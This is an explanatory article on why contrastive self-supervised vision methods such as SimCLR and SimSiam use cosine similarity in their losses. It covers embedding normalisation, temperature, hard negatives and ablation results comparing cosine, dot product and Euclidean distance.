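# Cosine similarity in self-supervised contrastive learning: why the loss uses it and what it implies for the geometry of embeddings

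## How SimCLR and SimSiam are trained, and where cosine similarity enters

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In computer vision the network is usually an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Contrastive methods make two randomly altered copies of an image and train the encoder to pull the embeddings of the two copies together and push the embeddings of other images away. People then reuse the encoder for classification, image search and other tasks where labels are scarce.

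Pulling embeddings together and pushing them apart requires a measure of closeness, usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that most self-supervised methods use this measure, and they take SimCLR and SimSiam as prototypes. SimCLR, which a Google team published in early 2020, is their standard contrastive method. SimSiam, which Facebook AI Research published later that year, does not push embeddings apart, so it is not strictly contrastive, but its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) consists only of a cosine.

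People who study a trained encoder often compare its features by cosine similarity because the loss uses it. This choice can matter a good deal in explainability research, where a method that highlights the pixels responsible for two images being "similar" first needs a single number for similarity. Whether the loss justifies the choice depends on which vectors it compared during training, and in SimCLR and SimSiam those are not the vectors people usually keep.

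### Dot product, length and angle

The dot product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a vector, written $\|u\|$, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Normalising a vector means dividing it by its length, which gives a vector of length 1, a point on the unit sphere. Cosine similarity is therefore the dot product of the two normalised vectors.

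The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Multiplying the first vector by 10 gives (30, 40), which raises the dot product to 240 and that vector's length to 50. The cosine is therefore still 240/250 = 0.96, but the squared Euclidean distance between the two points increases from 2 to 2,045.

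On the unit sphere distance and cosine carry the same information. Expanding the squared distance between any two vectors gives

$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v$$

and when both lengths are 1 this reduces to $2-2\cos(u,v)$. In the example the normalised vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each entry, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is 2 − 2 × 0.96. Once the vectors are normalised, then, a loss that shrinks squared distances and a loss that raises cosines push in the same direction, and a search for nearest neighbours returns the same list under either measure. Without normalisation none of this holds.

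### Normalised embeddings before SimCLR

Several ideas in SimCLR's loss came from face recognition, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, often someone absent from the training data. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network on labelled faces to output 128 numbers per face, normalised as the last step before the loss. The loss uses triplets: an anchor photograph, another photograph of the same person, and one of somebody else. The squared distance from the anchor to the other person's face must exceed the squared distance to the matching face by a margin of 0.2. By the identity above, this means the matching face's cosine with the anchor must be at least 0.1 higher. Because the outputs are normalised, squared distances run from 0 to 4. In one illustration, a threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, separates every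 matching pair of faces from every mismatched pair.

FaceNet directly trained the embeddings that its users compared. Earlier systems had trained a classifier on a fixed set of people, then used one of its intermediate layers to represent faces in general. Schroff and colleagues objected that this was indirect, since one could only hope that the layer would work for new faces.

Normalising features was already an important step in typical face-verification methods when *NormFace* (2017) brought it into training, changing the softmax classification loss to optimise cosine similarity instead of the dot product. On a standard face benchmark where its two models already scored above 98%, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. *NormFace* therefore chose the loss to suit the comparison, rather than inferring the comparison from the loss.

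Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, carried the approach over to images without labels. They treated every image as a class of its own, which for the ImageNet collection means about 1.2 million classes with one member each. A backbone, the main network, encodes the image; a further layer projects the result to 128 numbers; normalisation puts it on the unit sphere. The probability that an embedding $v$ belongs to image $i$ is then a softmax over dot products with the stored embeddings of all $n$ images:

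$$P(i\mid v)=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(v_j\cdot v/\tau)}$$

A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The scores are first divided by a temperature $\tau$, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the probabilities more sharply peaked. Wu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.07. Summing over a million images at every step is too slow, so they approximated the sum with 4,096 random samples.

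To classify a new image, Wu and colleagues took a vote among the 200 stored embeddings with the highest cosine to it. Each vote had weight $\exp(\cos/0.07)$, so a neighbour whose cosine was 0.1 higher counted about four times as much. They called training and testing "consistent" because both use the same measure between the same vectors, so in this case the loss directly justifies comparing images by cosine. On the small CIFAR-10 dataset, the neighbour vote reached 80.8% accuracy, against 75.4% for a linear classifier on the same features. With features trained using an ordinary softmax, which has a separate weight vector for each image and never compares two images directly, the two methods reached 63.0% and 60.3% respectively.

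### One image through SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) say in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* that almost every component of SimCLR, including the loss, had appeared in earlier work. They contributed the combination and a systematic study of which components matter.

SimCLR trains on batches of $N$ images, 4,096 by default. It makes two views of each image, each time cropping a random region and resizing it to the original size, distorting the colours at random, and applying a random blur. The two views form a positive pair. If the image shows a dog on a lawn, one view may be a greenish close-up of an ear and the other a pale picture of the whole animal. SimCLR distorts the colours because crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart,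 so without the distortion the network could match the views while learning little about what they show.

Each view passes through the backbone, a standard network called ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers. This is the backbone feature, $h$. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, turns $h$ into the projected embedding $z$, which has 128 numbers:

$$z=W^{(2)}\,\sigma\!\left(W^{(1)}h\right)$$

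The two $W$s are learned matrices and $\sigma$ replaces negative values by zero. Only now does SimCLR normalise and compare. The batch has produced $2N$ views, so each view has one positive partner and $2(N-1)$ negatives, the views of all the other images. At the default batch size that makes 8,190 negatives. SimCLR never selects them; whatever else is in the batch serves. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

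$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. It is a version of InfoNCE, the general softmax loss for picking out a positive from among negatives. The denominator sums over every view in the batch except $i$ itself, so the fraction is the probability the softmax gives the correct partner. SimCLR computes the loss in both directions, from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$, averages over the batch, and updates the backbone and projection head together.

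Suppose a batch contains two images, and one view has cosine 0.9 with its partner and cosines 0.3 and 0.1 with the two views of the other image. At temperature 0.5, the three exponentials are about 6.05, 1.82 and 1.22, so the partner's share of their sum is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. At temperature 0.1, the same cosines give a share of 0.997 and a loss of 0.003, and the gradient that would change the angles is close to zero.

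The negatives also rule out the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding. Positive pairs would then have a cosine of 1, but so would all the negative pairs, so the softmax would assign equal probability to all 8,191 candidates. The loss would be the natural logarithm of 8,191, about 9.0, which is no better than random guessing.

After training, SimCLR keeps the backbone and discards the projection head. To evaluate the backbone, Chen and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output $h$ with ImageNet's labels, a test called a linear probe. A ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data, and one four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start.

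### One image through SimSiam

SimSiam begins the same way. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, make two views of the dog, pass both through one backbone and one projection head, and obtain $z_1$ and $z_2$, which here have 2,048 numbers each. A further small network, the predictor, then takes $z_1$ and outputs a vector $p_1$ of the same size. Its middle layer is narrower, with 512 numbers, so it cannot easily just copy its input. The loss for this half of the comparison is the negative cosine between the prediction from one view and the embedding of the other:

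$$D(p_1,z_2)=-\frac{p_1}{\|p_1\|}\cdot\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|}$$

SimSiam also compares $p_2$ with $z_1$ and averages the two results. The loss uses no softmax, temperature or other images. Its minimum is −1, reached when each prediction points in the same direction as its target. Chen and He note that the loss is equivalent to the squared error between normalised vectors, up to a factor of 2, by the same $2-2\cos$ identity as before.

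With no negatives, the trivial solution becomes a real danger, since an encoder with one constant output for all images achieves a perfect −1. SimSiam's protection is a rule about gradients, the signals that tell each weight in the network how to change. In the term $D(p_1,z_2)$ the procedure treats $z_2$ as a fixed constant, so that the weights change only in response to the branch that produced $p_1$:

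$$L=\tfrac12 D(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2))+\tfrac12 D(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1))$$

Chen and He removed this stop-gradient and changed nothing else. The loss dropped to −1 almost immediately, the normalised outputs stopped varying from image to image, and a linear probe scored 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With the stop-gradient in place, the probe scored 67.7%, and each coordinate of the normalised embedding had a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022, close to the value for points scattered in all directions. Both runs normalised their vectors, so putting embeddings on a sphere does not by itself keep them apart.

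Removing the predictor also drops accuracy to 0.1%, because the symmetrised loss then has a gradient in the same direction as it would with no stop-gradient, only half as large. Chen and He suggest that the predictor learns to estimate an image's average embedding over all its possible views. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's embedding as the target, and this variant reached 55.0%. If they are right, SimSiam's cosine compares one view's embedding with an estimate of the image's average embedding. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain why the constant solution fails to appear, which they leave as an empirical observation.

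### The backbone feature never enters the cosine

Set side by side, with ResNet-50 as the backbone, the two procedures look like this:

| | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors inside the cosine | $z$ of one view, $z$ of another | $p$ of one view, $z$ of the other |
| Size of those vectors | 128 | 2,048 |
| Negatives | all views of other images in the batch | none |
| Loss | softmax over cosines divided by temperature | minus the cosine |
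| Vector used after training | $h$ | $h$ |

SimSiam's linear probe, like SimCLR's, takes $h$, the output of the backbone's final pooling layer, as its input. (The SimSiam paper itself uses $h$ for the predictor and $f$ for the backbone and projection head together.) Chen and colleagues kept $h$ in SimCLR because it did clearly better than $z$ in their linear probe. They thus returned to the arrangement FaceNet had set out to avoid, in which the representation comes from an intermediate layer but the loss is applied to a later one.

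Cosine still constrains $h$, but only through the projection head. *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020) describes SimCLR's head and cosine together as a parametrised similarity measure. Writing $g$ for the projection head, the measure that training shapes is

$$s(h,h')=\cos\big(g(h),\,g(h')\big)$$

and this can differ a great deal from $\cos(h,h')$. Suppose that two backbone features are (1, 0) and (1, 3). Their cosine is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. A projection head that keeps the first number and shrinks the second to a tenth turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 0.3), whose cosine is 0.96. The loss would register a well-matched pair, and someone comparing the backbone features would see two images with little in common. Real heads are larger and nonlinear, and how far trained ones depart from preserving angles is a matter for measurement.

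Other measures could replace cosine in the last step. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) treats standard contrastive learning as a special case of a wider family of alignment measures. In the standard case, encoder outputs are normalised so that only their alignment matters, not their magnitude. Using cosine for $z$ and $p$ in SimCLR and SimSiam was therefore a design choice. Wu and colleagues' choice of cosine for their 128 numbers also determined how to compare images after training, but training with cosine does not determine how to compare $h$.

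## What the arithmetic of the loss shows: why vector length is removed

A softmax accepts any scores, so a contrastive loss can use plain dot products. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2025), the original InfoNCE loss of 2018 did so, and the temperature was added later. Most later methods also divide the dot product by the vectors' lengths, for reasons that simple arithmetic shows.

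### The length shortcut

Suppose a view has one positive and one negative, with raw dot products of 0.5 and 0.4. The positive's share of the softmax is 0.525 and the loss is 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 it would be if both had equal shares. If every vector becomes ten times longer, the dot products become 50 and 40, and the loss falls to about 0.00005. But no vector has changed direction, so the positive and the negative are no better separated by angle than before.

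To see that this is general, write $s_+$ for the positive's score and $s_k$ for the score of negative $k$. The loss is then

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_k \exp\big(-(s_+-s_k)\big)\Big)$$

Lengthening every vector by a factor $c$ multiplies each gap $s_+-s_k$ by $c^2$. If the positive already outscores every negative, each exponential shrinks and the loss approaches zero as $c$ grows, however small the gaps were at first. If the positive scores lower than a negative, that gap is negative, and lengthening the vectors widens it. For example, with scores of 0.4 for the positive and 0.5 for a single negative, the loss is 0.744, and shortening the vectors lowers it towards 0.693.

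Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*, proved the corresponding result for ordinary classifiers, where each class has a weight vector in place of a second view. With all directions fixed, the softmax loss keeps falling as the feature of a correctly classified image gets longer, though by less and less. They credit *NormFace* with a similar proposition. With ten classes, unit-length weights at least 90 degrees apart and a feature pointing straight at its own class, a length of 10 gives a probability above 0.999, and beyond that the gradient is close to zero. In a small network they trained on handwritten digits, features had an average length of 317.

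The lengthening is also uneven. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) reports that when a batch mixes good and bad photographs, training lowers the softmax loss by lengthening the features of easy faces and ignoring the hard ones. This hurts face verification, where a system's usefulness depends on how well it handles the hard photographs.

*Learning Towards the Largest Margins* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier's softmax loss can reach its lowest possible value while the angle between classes is arbitrarily small, unless both the features and the class weight vectors have fixed length. A similar construction works for a contrastive loss. Suppose both views of one image have the embedding (100, 3) and both views of another have (100, −3). The positive dot product is 10,009 and each negative one is 9,991, a gap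 of 18, so the loss is about 0.00000003. Yet the two images are only 3.4 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.998, so anyone comparing them by angle would take them for near-duplicates.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but real training is seldom that extreme. Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary, unnormalised classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and found that its two closest class vectors were 82 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in the best possible arrangement.

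Yuan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own proof. They treated length as useful but underused by the softmax loss, and added a term that rewards longer features for correctly classified images. Accuracy on the digits rose from 88.6% to 89.4%. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different tasks. A classifier uses the same dot products at test time as in training, so a longer feature does make its decisions firmer. Face verification systems, as Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa point out, are usually trained with a softmax loss but score pairs of faces by cosine, which the loss does not optimise. They removed this mismatch by forcing all features to one fixed length. Reducing the loss by changing length does not improve a comparison that uses only angles.

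### SimSiam without normalisation

SimSiam has no softmax, so with a raw dot product its loss would be $-p\cdot z$, which has no lower bound. For a prediction $p$ and a target $z$ at 60 degrees to each other, this loss is −0.5 when both have length 1, −50 at length 10 and −5,000 at length 100. Training could therefore lower it forever by lengthening the vectors, without improving the angle. The gradient with respect to $p$ is $-z$ however long $p$ is, whereas in InfoNCE the gradient approaches zero as the positive's share approaches 1.

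Replacing the dot product with squared distance gives the loss a lower bound of zero, but it opens another shortcut, because shrinking the vectors also lowers the distance. The points (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a squared distance of 2. At a tenth of the length, their squared distance is 0.02, though the angle between them is the same. Cosine similarity prevents both shortcuts because it is bounded and does not depend on length.

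### A common length acts as a temperature

Suppose that all embeddings happen to have the same length $r$. Then

$$u\cdot v=r^2\cos(u,v)=\frac{\cos(u,v)}{1/r^2}$$

and a softmax over dot products is the same thing as a softmax over cosines at temperature $1/r^2$. Length 1 corresponds to temperature 1, length 10 to temperature 0.01, and a temperature of 0.1 to a length of about 3.2. In the opening example, making the vectors ten times longer had exactly the effect of dividing the temperature by 100.

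Real embeddings differ in length, so the temperature, $1/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, differs from pair to pair. The length of the view being matched scales all its scores together, so the network can make the comparison sharper for some images than for others. The length of a candidate scales only that candidate's score, which can change the ranking. For example, if the view has length 1, candidate A has cosine 0.9 and length 1, and candidate B has cosine 0.5 and length 2, the dot products are 0.9 and 1.0. B scores higher although A is much closer to the view in direction. After normalisation, the score depends only on the angle, and the experimenter sets one temperature for all inputs.

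Some researchers have partly undone that uniformity. Kim and Kim cite methods that learn a separate temperature for each image, or compute it from the input as a measure of uncertainty. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, learns a single temperature for all pairs by multiplying every cosine by $\exp(t)$ and training $t$ along with the network. This leaves the length shortcut available through $t$, since raising $t$ lowers the loss once positives outscore negatives. But raising $t$ cannot favour easy images over hard ones or change which candidate ranks first.

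### Why bounded scores need a temperature

Normalisation also creates a problem. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at temperature 1 their exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72. The positive's term in the loss can therefore be at most about 7.4 times as large as a single negative's, and there are usually thousands of negatives.

Consider a view whose positive has cosine 1, the best possible, and whose 1,000 negatives all sit at right angles to it. For most purposes that is a solved case. At temperature $\tau$ its loss is $\log(1+1000\,e^{-1/\tau})$:

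| Temperature | Loss | Positive's share of the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.92 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 95.7% |

Guessing at random would give 6.91. At temperature 1, then, a perfect positive and a thousand unrelated negatives improve on guessing by just 1.

The blog post *Why the Temperature Matters for Contrastive Loss* notes that at temperature 1 the loss would keep falling if negatives moved more than a right angle away, and objects that a right angle should be enough. The negatives also have very little room to move past a right angle. If $n$ unit vectors spread out as evenly as possible, with enough dimensions available, every pair has cosine $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.001 for 1,001 images.

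*NormFace* turned this into a lower bound on the loss. The face-recognition survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) summarises its result as a proof that scaling features and weights to length 1 leaves the softmax loss trapped at a very high value. *CosFace* (2018), another face-recognition method, states an equivalent condition on the scale $s$, which is $1/\tau$ in the notation used here. For $n$ classes and a desired probability $P$ for the right one, it requires

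$$s\ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{n}\,\log\frac{(n-1)P}{1-P}$$

Solving for the loss, $-\log P$, gives the floor

$$\ell\ \ge\ \log\Big(1+(n-1)\exp\Big(-\frac{n}{n-1}\,s\Big)\Big)$$

The fraction $n/(n-1)$ is the gap between the positive's cosine of 1 and the negatives' cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. With $n=1001$, the minimum loss is 5.91 at temperature 1 and 0.044 at temperature 0.1, so the solved case in the table had already reached this minimum to the precision shown.

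Zhou and colleagues object that *NormFace* derived its bound by assuming that every feature coincides with its class vector, which need not hold during training. For instance, if two class vectors are held fixed, the best feature for the first class points along the difference between them, not along the first vector. Zhou and colleagues prove, without this assumption, that the loss is lowest when the class vectors are evenly spread and each feature lies on its class vector. Their theorem covers balanced classes with at most one more class than there are dimensions. The minimum loss equals the *NormFace* bound, so the bound holds in that setting.

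The condition from *CosFace* also limits the temperature, which must be 0.11 or less to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 among 1,001 candidates. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the limit is about 0.06, close to the 0.07 that Wu and colleagues used. The limit falls slowly as candidates are added, because its inverse grows only with the logarithm of their number.

A high floor on the loss does not by itself prevent learning. SimCLR's default temperature is 0.5, and with 8,190 negatives the loss can then get no lower than about 7.0, compared with 9.0 for guessing. But high temperatures weaken the distinction between positive pairs that are already aligned and those that are not. The pull on a positive pair is proportional to one minus the positive's share. With 1,000 negatives at right angles and temperature 1, that factor is 0.997 for a pair at cosine 1 and 0.999 for a pair at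 cosine 0, so the loss pulls about equally on both. At temperature 0.1 the factors are 0.04 and 0.999. Chen and colleagues list normalised embeddings and a suitable temperature together as conditions for good results, and their training experiments support this.

### Low temperatures concentrate on the hardest negatives

Temperature also determines which negatives the loss pushes away. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiated InfoNCE with respect to each similarity. The total push on the negatives always equals the pull on the positive, and negative $j$ receives the fraction

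$$r_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over negatives only. This is another softmax. A negative that lies close to the view in question, known as a hard negative, takes a larger share, and lowering the temperature enlarges it. With three negatives at cosines 0.7, 0.4 and 0 the shares are as follows:

| Temperature | Cosine 0.7 | Cosine 0.4 | Cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
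| 1 | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.07 | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

Wang and Liu proved that the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, strictly decreases as the temperature falls, unless all the negatives are equally similar. They also showed that as the temperature goes to infinity, InfoNCE becomes a simple loss that raises the positive cosine and lowers every negative cosine with equal force. As the temperature goes to zero, it becomes FaceNet's triplet loss with the margin set to zero, where only the closest negative counts, and only if it is closer than the positive.

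The zero-temperature version learned nothing useful. The infinite-temperature version, which pushes all negatives away with equal force, reached 48.1% in a linear probe on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 75.1% for InfoNCE at temperature 0.3. When Wang and Liu applied the infinite-temperature loss to only the 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy rose to 74.3%. Explicitly selecting hard negatives thus recovered nearly all of the softmax's advantage, which is good evidence that much of that advantage comes from its emphasis on them.

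The emphasis on the nearest negatives can go too far, because training without labels gives no way to tell which negatives are really different. If the image is a dog on a lawn, its nearest negative may well be another dog on another lawn, and at a low temperature the loss mainly pushes the two apart. On ImageNet100, accuracy was 71.5% at temperature 0.07, 75.1% at 0.3 and 63.6% at 1, and the best temperature on all four of Wang and Liu's datasets was 0.2 or 0.3. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) addresses the same dilemma by adapting the temperature during training.

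Wang and Liu computed the average cosine between images of the same class in ImageNet100, using models trained with the same data and architecture but different temperatures. The average was 0.09 at a temperature of 0.07, 0.38 at 0.3 and 0.46 at 1. A cosine of 0.4 between two images may therefore be unremarkable in one model and exceptional in another, depending on the temperature used in training.

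### Replacing the temperature

Published temperatures range widely. Kim and Kim collected values of 0.07, 0.1, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5 from six well-known papers, and they trace the need for tuning to a conflict in the gradient. Let one positive have cosine $C$ and one negative have cosine $-C$, so that training should bring $C$ to 1. The size of the gradient with respect to $C$ is

$$\frac{2/\tau}{1+\exp(2C/\tau)}$$

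At temperature 1, this is still 0.24 when $C=1$, where no further improvement is possible. At temperature 0.1, it is already down to 0.0009 at $C=0.5$, when both angles are still 60 degrees from their ideal. A temperature of 0.25 works reasonably well in this example, but the right value depends on the number of negatives.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with labelled data fit this account. They trained the *NormFace* loss on CIFAR-10 at three scales, equivalent to temperatures of 0.1, 0.05 and about 0.016. The smallest angle between two class vectors was 94, 74 and 37 degrees, while accuracy stayed at about 94%. At the lowest temperature, a modest difference in cosine already brings the loss close to zero, so training does little more to widen the angles. Normalising therefore does not guarantee large angles, and at 37 degrees the classes were closer together than in the unnormalised classifier.

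Kim and Kim propose to drop the temperature and stretch the cosine instead. They rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, as if it were a probability, and take the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{1+\cos(u,v)}{1-\cos(u,v)}=2\,\mathrm{arctanh}\big(\cos(u,v)\big)$$

The result runs from minus infinity to infinity, so the softmax can reach any probability. In the example with one positive and one negative, the gradient is 0.53 at $C=0.5$ and reaches zero only at $C=1$. In a sense the function has a built-in temperature. Its slope matches a temperature of 0.5 at cosine 0 and 0.095 at cosine 0.9, so it gets steeper as the angle between two vectors shrinks.

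They put the function into SimCLR and trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 84.65% accuracy, against 84.43% for the best of four temperatures and 80.69% for the worst. The standard deviation across ten runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the method roughly matched a well-tuned temperature. Results for citation networks and anomaly detection were similar, with small average gains over the best temperature. The practical benefit is that no temperature search is needed. The function still takes only the cosine as input, so these results give no reason to bring vector length back.

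### Cosine and distance are the same choice on the sphere

Since $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$ for vectors of length 1, the exponential inside InfoNCE can be rewritten as

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\cos(u,v)}{\tau}\Big)=e^{1/\tau}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)$$

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel, the bell curve applied to the distance between two points, and the temperature $\tau$ is its variance. The constant $e^{1/\tau}$ appears in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the cosine and Gaussian forms of the loss have identical values and gradients. At temperature 0.1, the width of the bell curve (its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\tau}$) is about 0.32, on a sphere where the greatest possible distance is 2.

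Without normalisation the two part company, and Baptista and colleagues treat them as separate models. Expanding the squared distance shows where they differ:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{u\cdot v}{\tau}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\tau}\Big)$$

If $u$ is the view being matched, its length factor is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax. The factor for the candidate $v$ remains and lowers the scores of long vectors. In the earlier example, candidate B had a higher dot product with the view than A, 1.0 to 0.9, but A is much closer to the view, with a squared distance of 0.2 compared with 3 for B. Using distance still leaves the length shortcut, however. If the positive is closer than every negative, making all vectors ten times longer multiplies every difference in squared distance by 100, and the loss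 falls towards zero with the angles unchanged.

The important choice in designing the loss is therefore whether to normalise the vectors. Using cosine in the loss is no reason to prefer it to Euclidean distance when later comparing the same normalised vectors.

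## What training experiments show: cosine against dot product and Euclidean distance

There are mathematical reasons to remove vector length from the loss, but they cannot predict how much accuracy this gains. Researchers measure the gain with ablations, in which they train a network, change one component, train it again and compare the results. Replacing cosine similarity has had effects ranging from a drop of 65 percentage points to a small gain, and most of that variation seems to come from how well the rest of the training suited the alternative.

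### The ablations in the original papers

Chen and colleagues tested normalisation and temperature together when they developed SimCLR on ImageNet. They measured how often the network matched a view to its partner among 4,096 candidates, which is the task the network is trained on, and they trained a linear probe on the backbone feature. They also recorded the entropy of the softmax, which is 0 when all the probability falls on one candidate and 8.3 when it is spread evenly over all 4,096.

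| Normalised | Temperature | Linear probe | Contrastive accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.05 | 59.7% | 90.5% | 1.0 |
| yes | 0.1 | 64.4% | 87.8% | 4.5 |
| yes | 0.5 | 60.7% | 68.2% | 8.2 |
| yes | 1 | 58.0% | 59.1% | 8.3 |
| no | 10 | 57.2% | 91.7% | 0.5 |
| no | 100 | 57.0% | 92.1% | 0.5 |

The unnormalised networks did better than any normalised one at the contrastive task but worse than all of them on the linear probe. Dot products are only part of the reason, since the normalised networks show a similar mismatch: of the four, the one trained at temperature 0.05 was best at the contrastive task but only third on the probe. Success at the contrastive task is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the features, whichever similarity the loss uses.

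Without normalisation, the two runs ended with the same entropy even though their temperatures differed by a factor of ten. This suggests that the networks compensated by changing the length of their vectors. Scaling all the vectors has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a network can cancel a tenfold rise in temperature by making its vectors about 3.2 times longer. The normalised networks cannot change their vector lengths, and their entropy follows the temperature.

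The gain from normalisation depends on which rows one compares. The best normalised run beats the best unnormalised run by 7.2 points, but the normalised run at temperature 1 beats that same run by only 0.8. The unnormalised runs cover only two settings and share no temperature with the normalised runs. The experiment therefore supports combining normalisation with a well-chosen temperature, but gives little evidence for normalisation alone.

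Accuracy with cosine similarity also depends on the loss. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared SimCLR's softmax loss with two alternatives, using normalised embeddings for all three and tuning each loss separately. The softmax reached 63.9% accuracy, a logistic loss 51.6% and a margin loss like FaceNet's 50.9%. Restricting the logistic and margin losses to fairly hard negatives raised them to 57.9% and 57.5%. Replacing the softmax could therefore lower accuracy more than removing normalisation did.

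For SimSiam, Chen and He replaced the cosine with a cross-entropy. They put the prediction $p$ and the target $z$ through a softmax over their 2,048 coordinates, as if each coordinate were a category, and penalised the mismatch:

$$D(p_1,z_2)=-\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_2)\cdot\log\mathrm{softmax}(p_1)$$

Vector length affects this cross-entropy loss because a longer vector gives a sharper distribution. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the linear probe scored 63.2%, compared with 68.1% for cosine. The network did not collapse to a constant output, so SimSiam does not need cosine similarity to avoid the trivial solution. The 4.9-point gap is harder to interpret because Chen and He left all the hyperparameters unchanged and acknowledge that these may not suit the new loss. *Learning the Relation between Similarity Loss and Clustering Loss in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also notes that they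 used no temperature in the cross-entropy, the obvious setting to adjust.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, contains the most informative of the early ablations. Like SimSiam, BYOL has a predictor and no negatives, but its targets come from a second encoder whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first's. Its loss is the squared distance between the normalised prediction and the normalised target, which equals $2-2\cos$. The ablation kept the squared distance and changed only the normalisation. Each version was trained for 300 passes through ImageNet.

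| Normalisation | Length of each vector in the loss | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| division by length | 1 | 72.5% |
| layer normalisation | 1 | 72.5% |
| none | unrestricted | 67.4% |
| batch normalisation | varies, mean square 1 | 65.3% |

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates from each of them and then rescales the vector. With the scaling BYOL used, the result has length 1, so the loss compares vectors by the correlation between their coordinates, which is their cosine similarity after the averages are subtracted. Batch normalisation instead rescales each coordinate across the batch, so individual vectors can still differ in length. The two versions that fix every vector's length score the same, 5 to 7 points higher than the two that don't. This suggests that fixing the length is what helps, though batch normalisation also rescales the coordinates relative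 to one another, which could hurt for other reasons.

Without normalisation, the projected embeddings grew to a length of about 3 million during the first 100 passes and then stayed there, even though minimising a squared distance seems likely to shrink them. BYOL treats the target as fixed at each step, so the network cannot shrink both vectors at once, but this does not explain why they grew. The features still reached 67.4% accuracy, so embeddings can be extremely long and the features still useful, at least when the loss has no softmax.

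### Why one comparison found a 65-point gap

A later test of the same choice found a much larger gap. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) derives a loss close to SimCLR's from a supervised one. The derivation assumes cosine similarity and normalised embeddings, and Lee tested what happens without them. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the linear probe scored 65.98% for cosine, 10.63% for negative Euclidean distance without normalisation and 0.43% for the dot product without normalisation, where chance is 0.1%. Noise cannot explain these differences, since five runs of a related loss on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.07 points.

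SimCLR lost only about 7 points without normalisation. The difference from Lee's result is most likely due to temperature. Chen and colleagues raised it to 10 or 100 for their unnormalised runs, whereas Lee changed only the similarity measure, keeping the temperature at 0.5 and the learning rate at 0.1. Lee reports no retuning of either.

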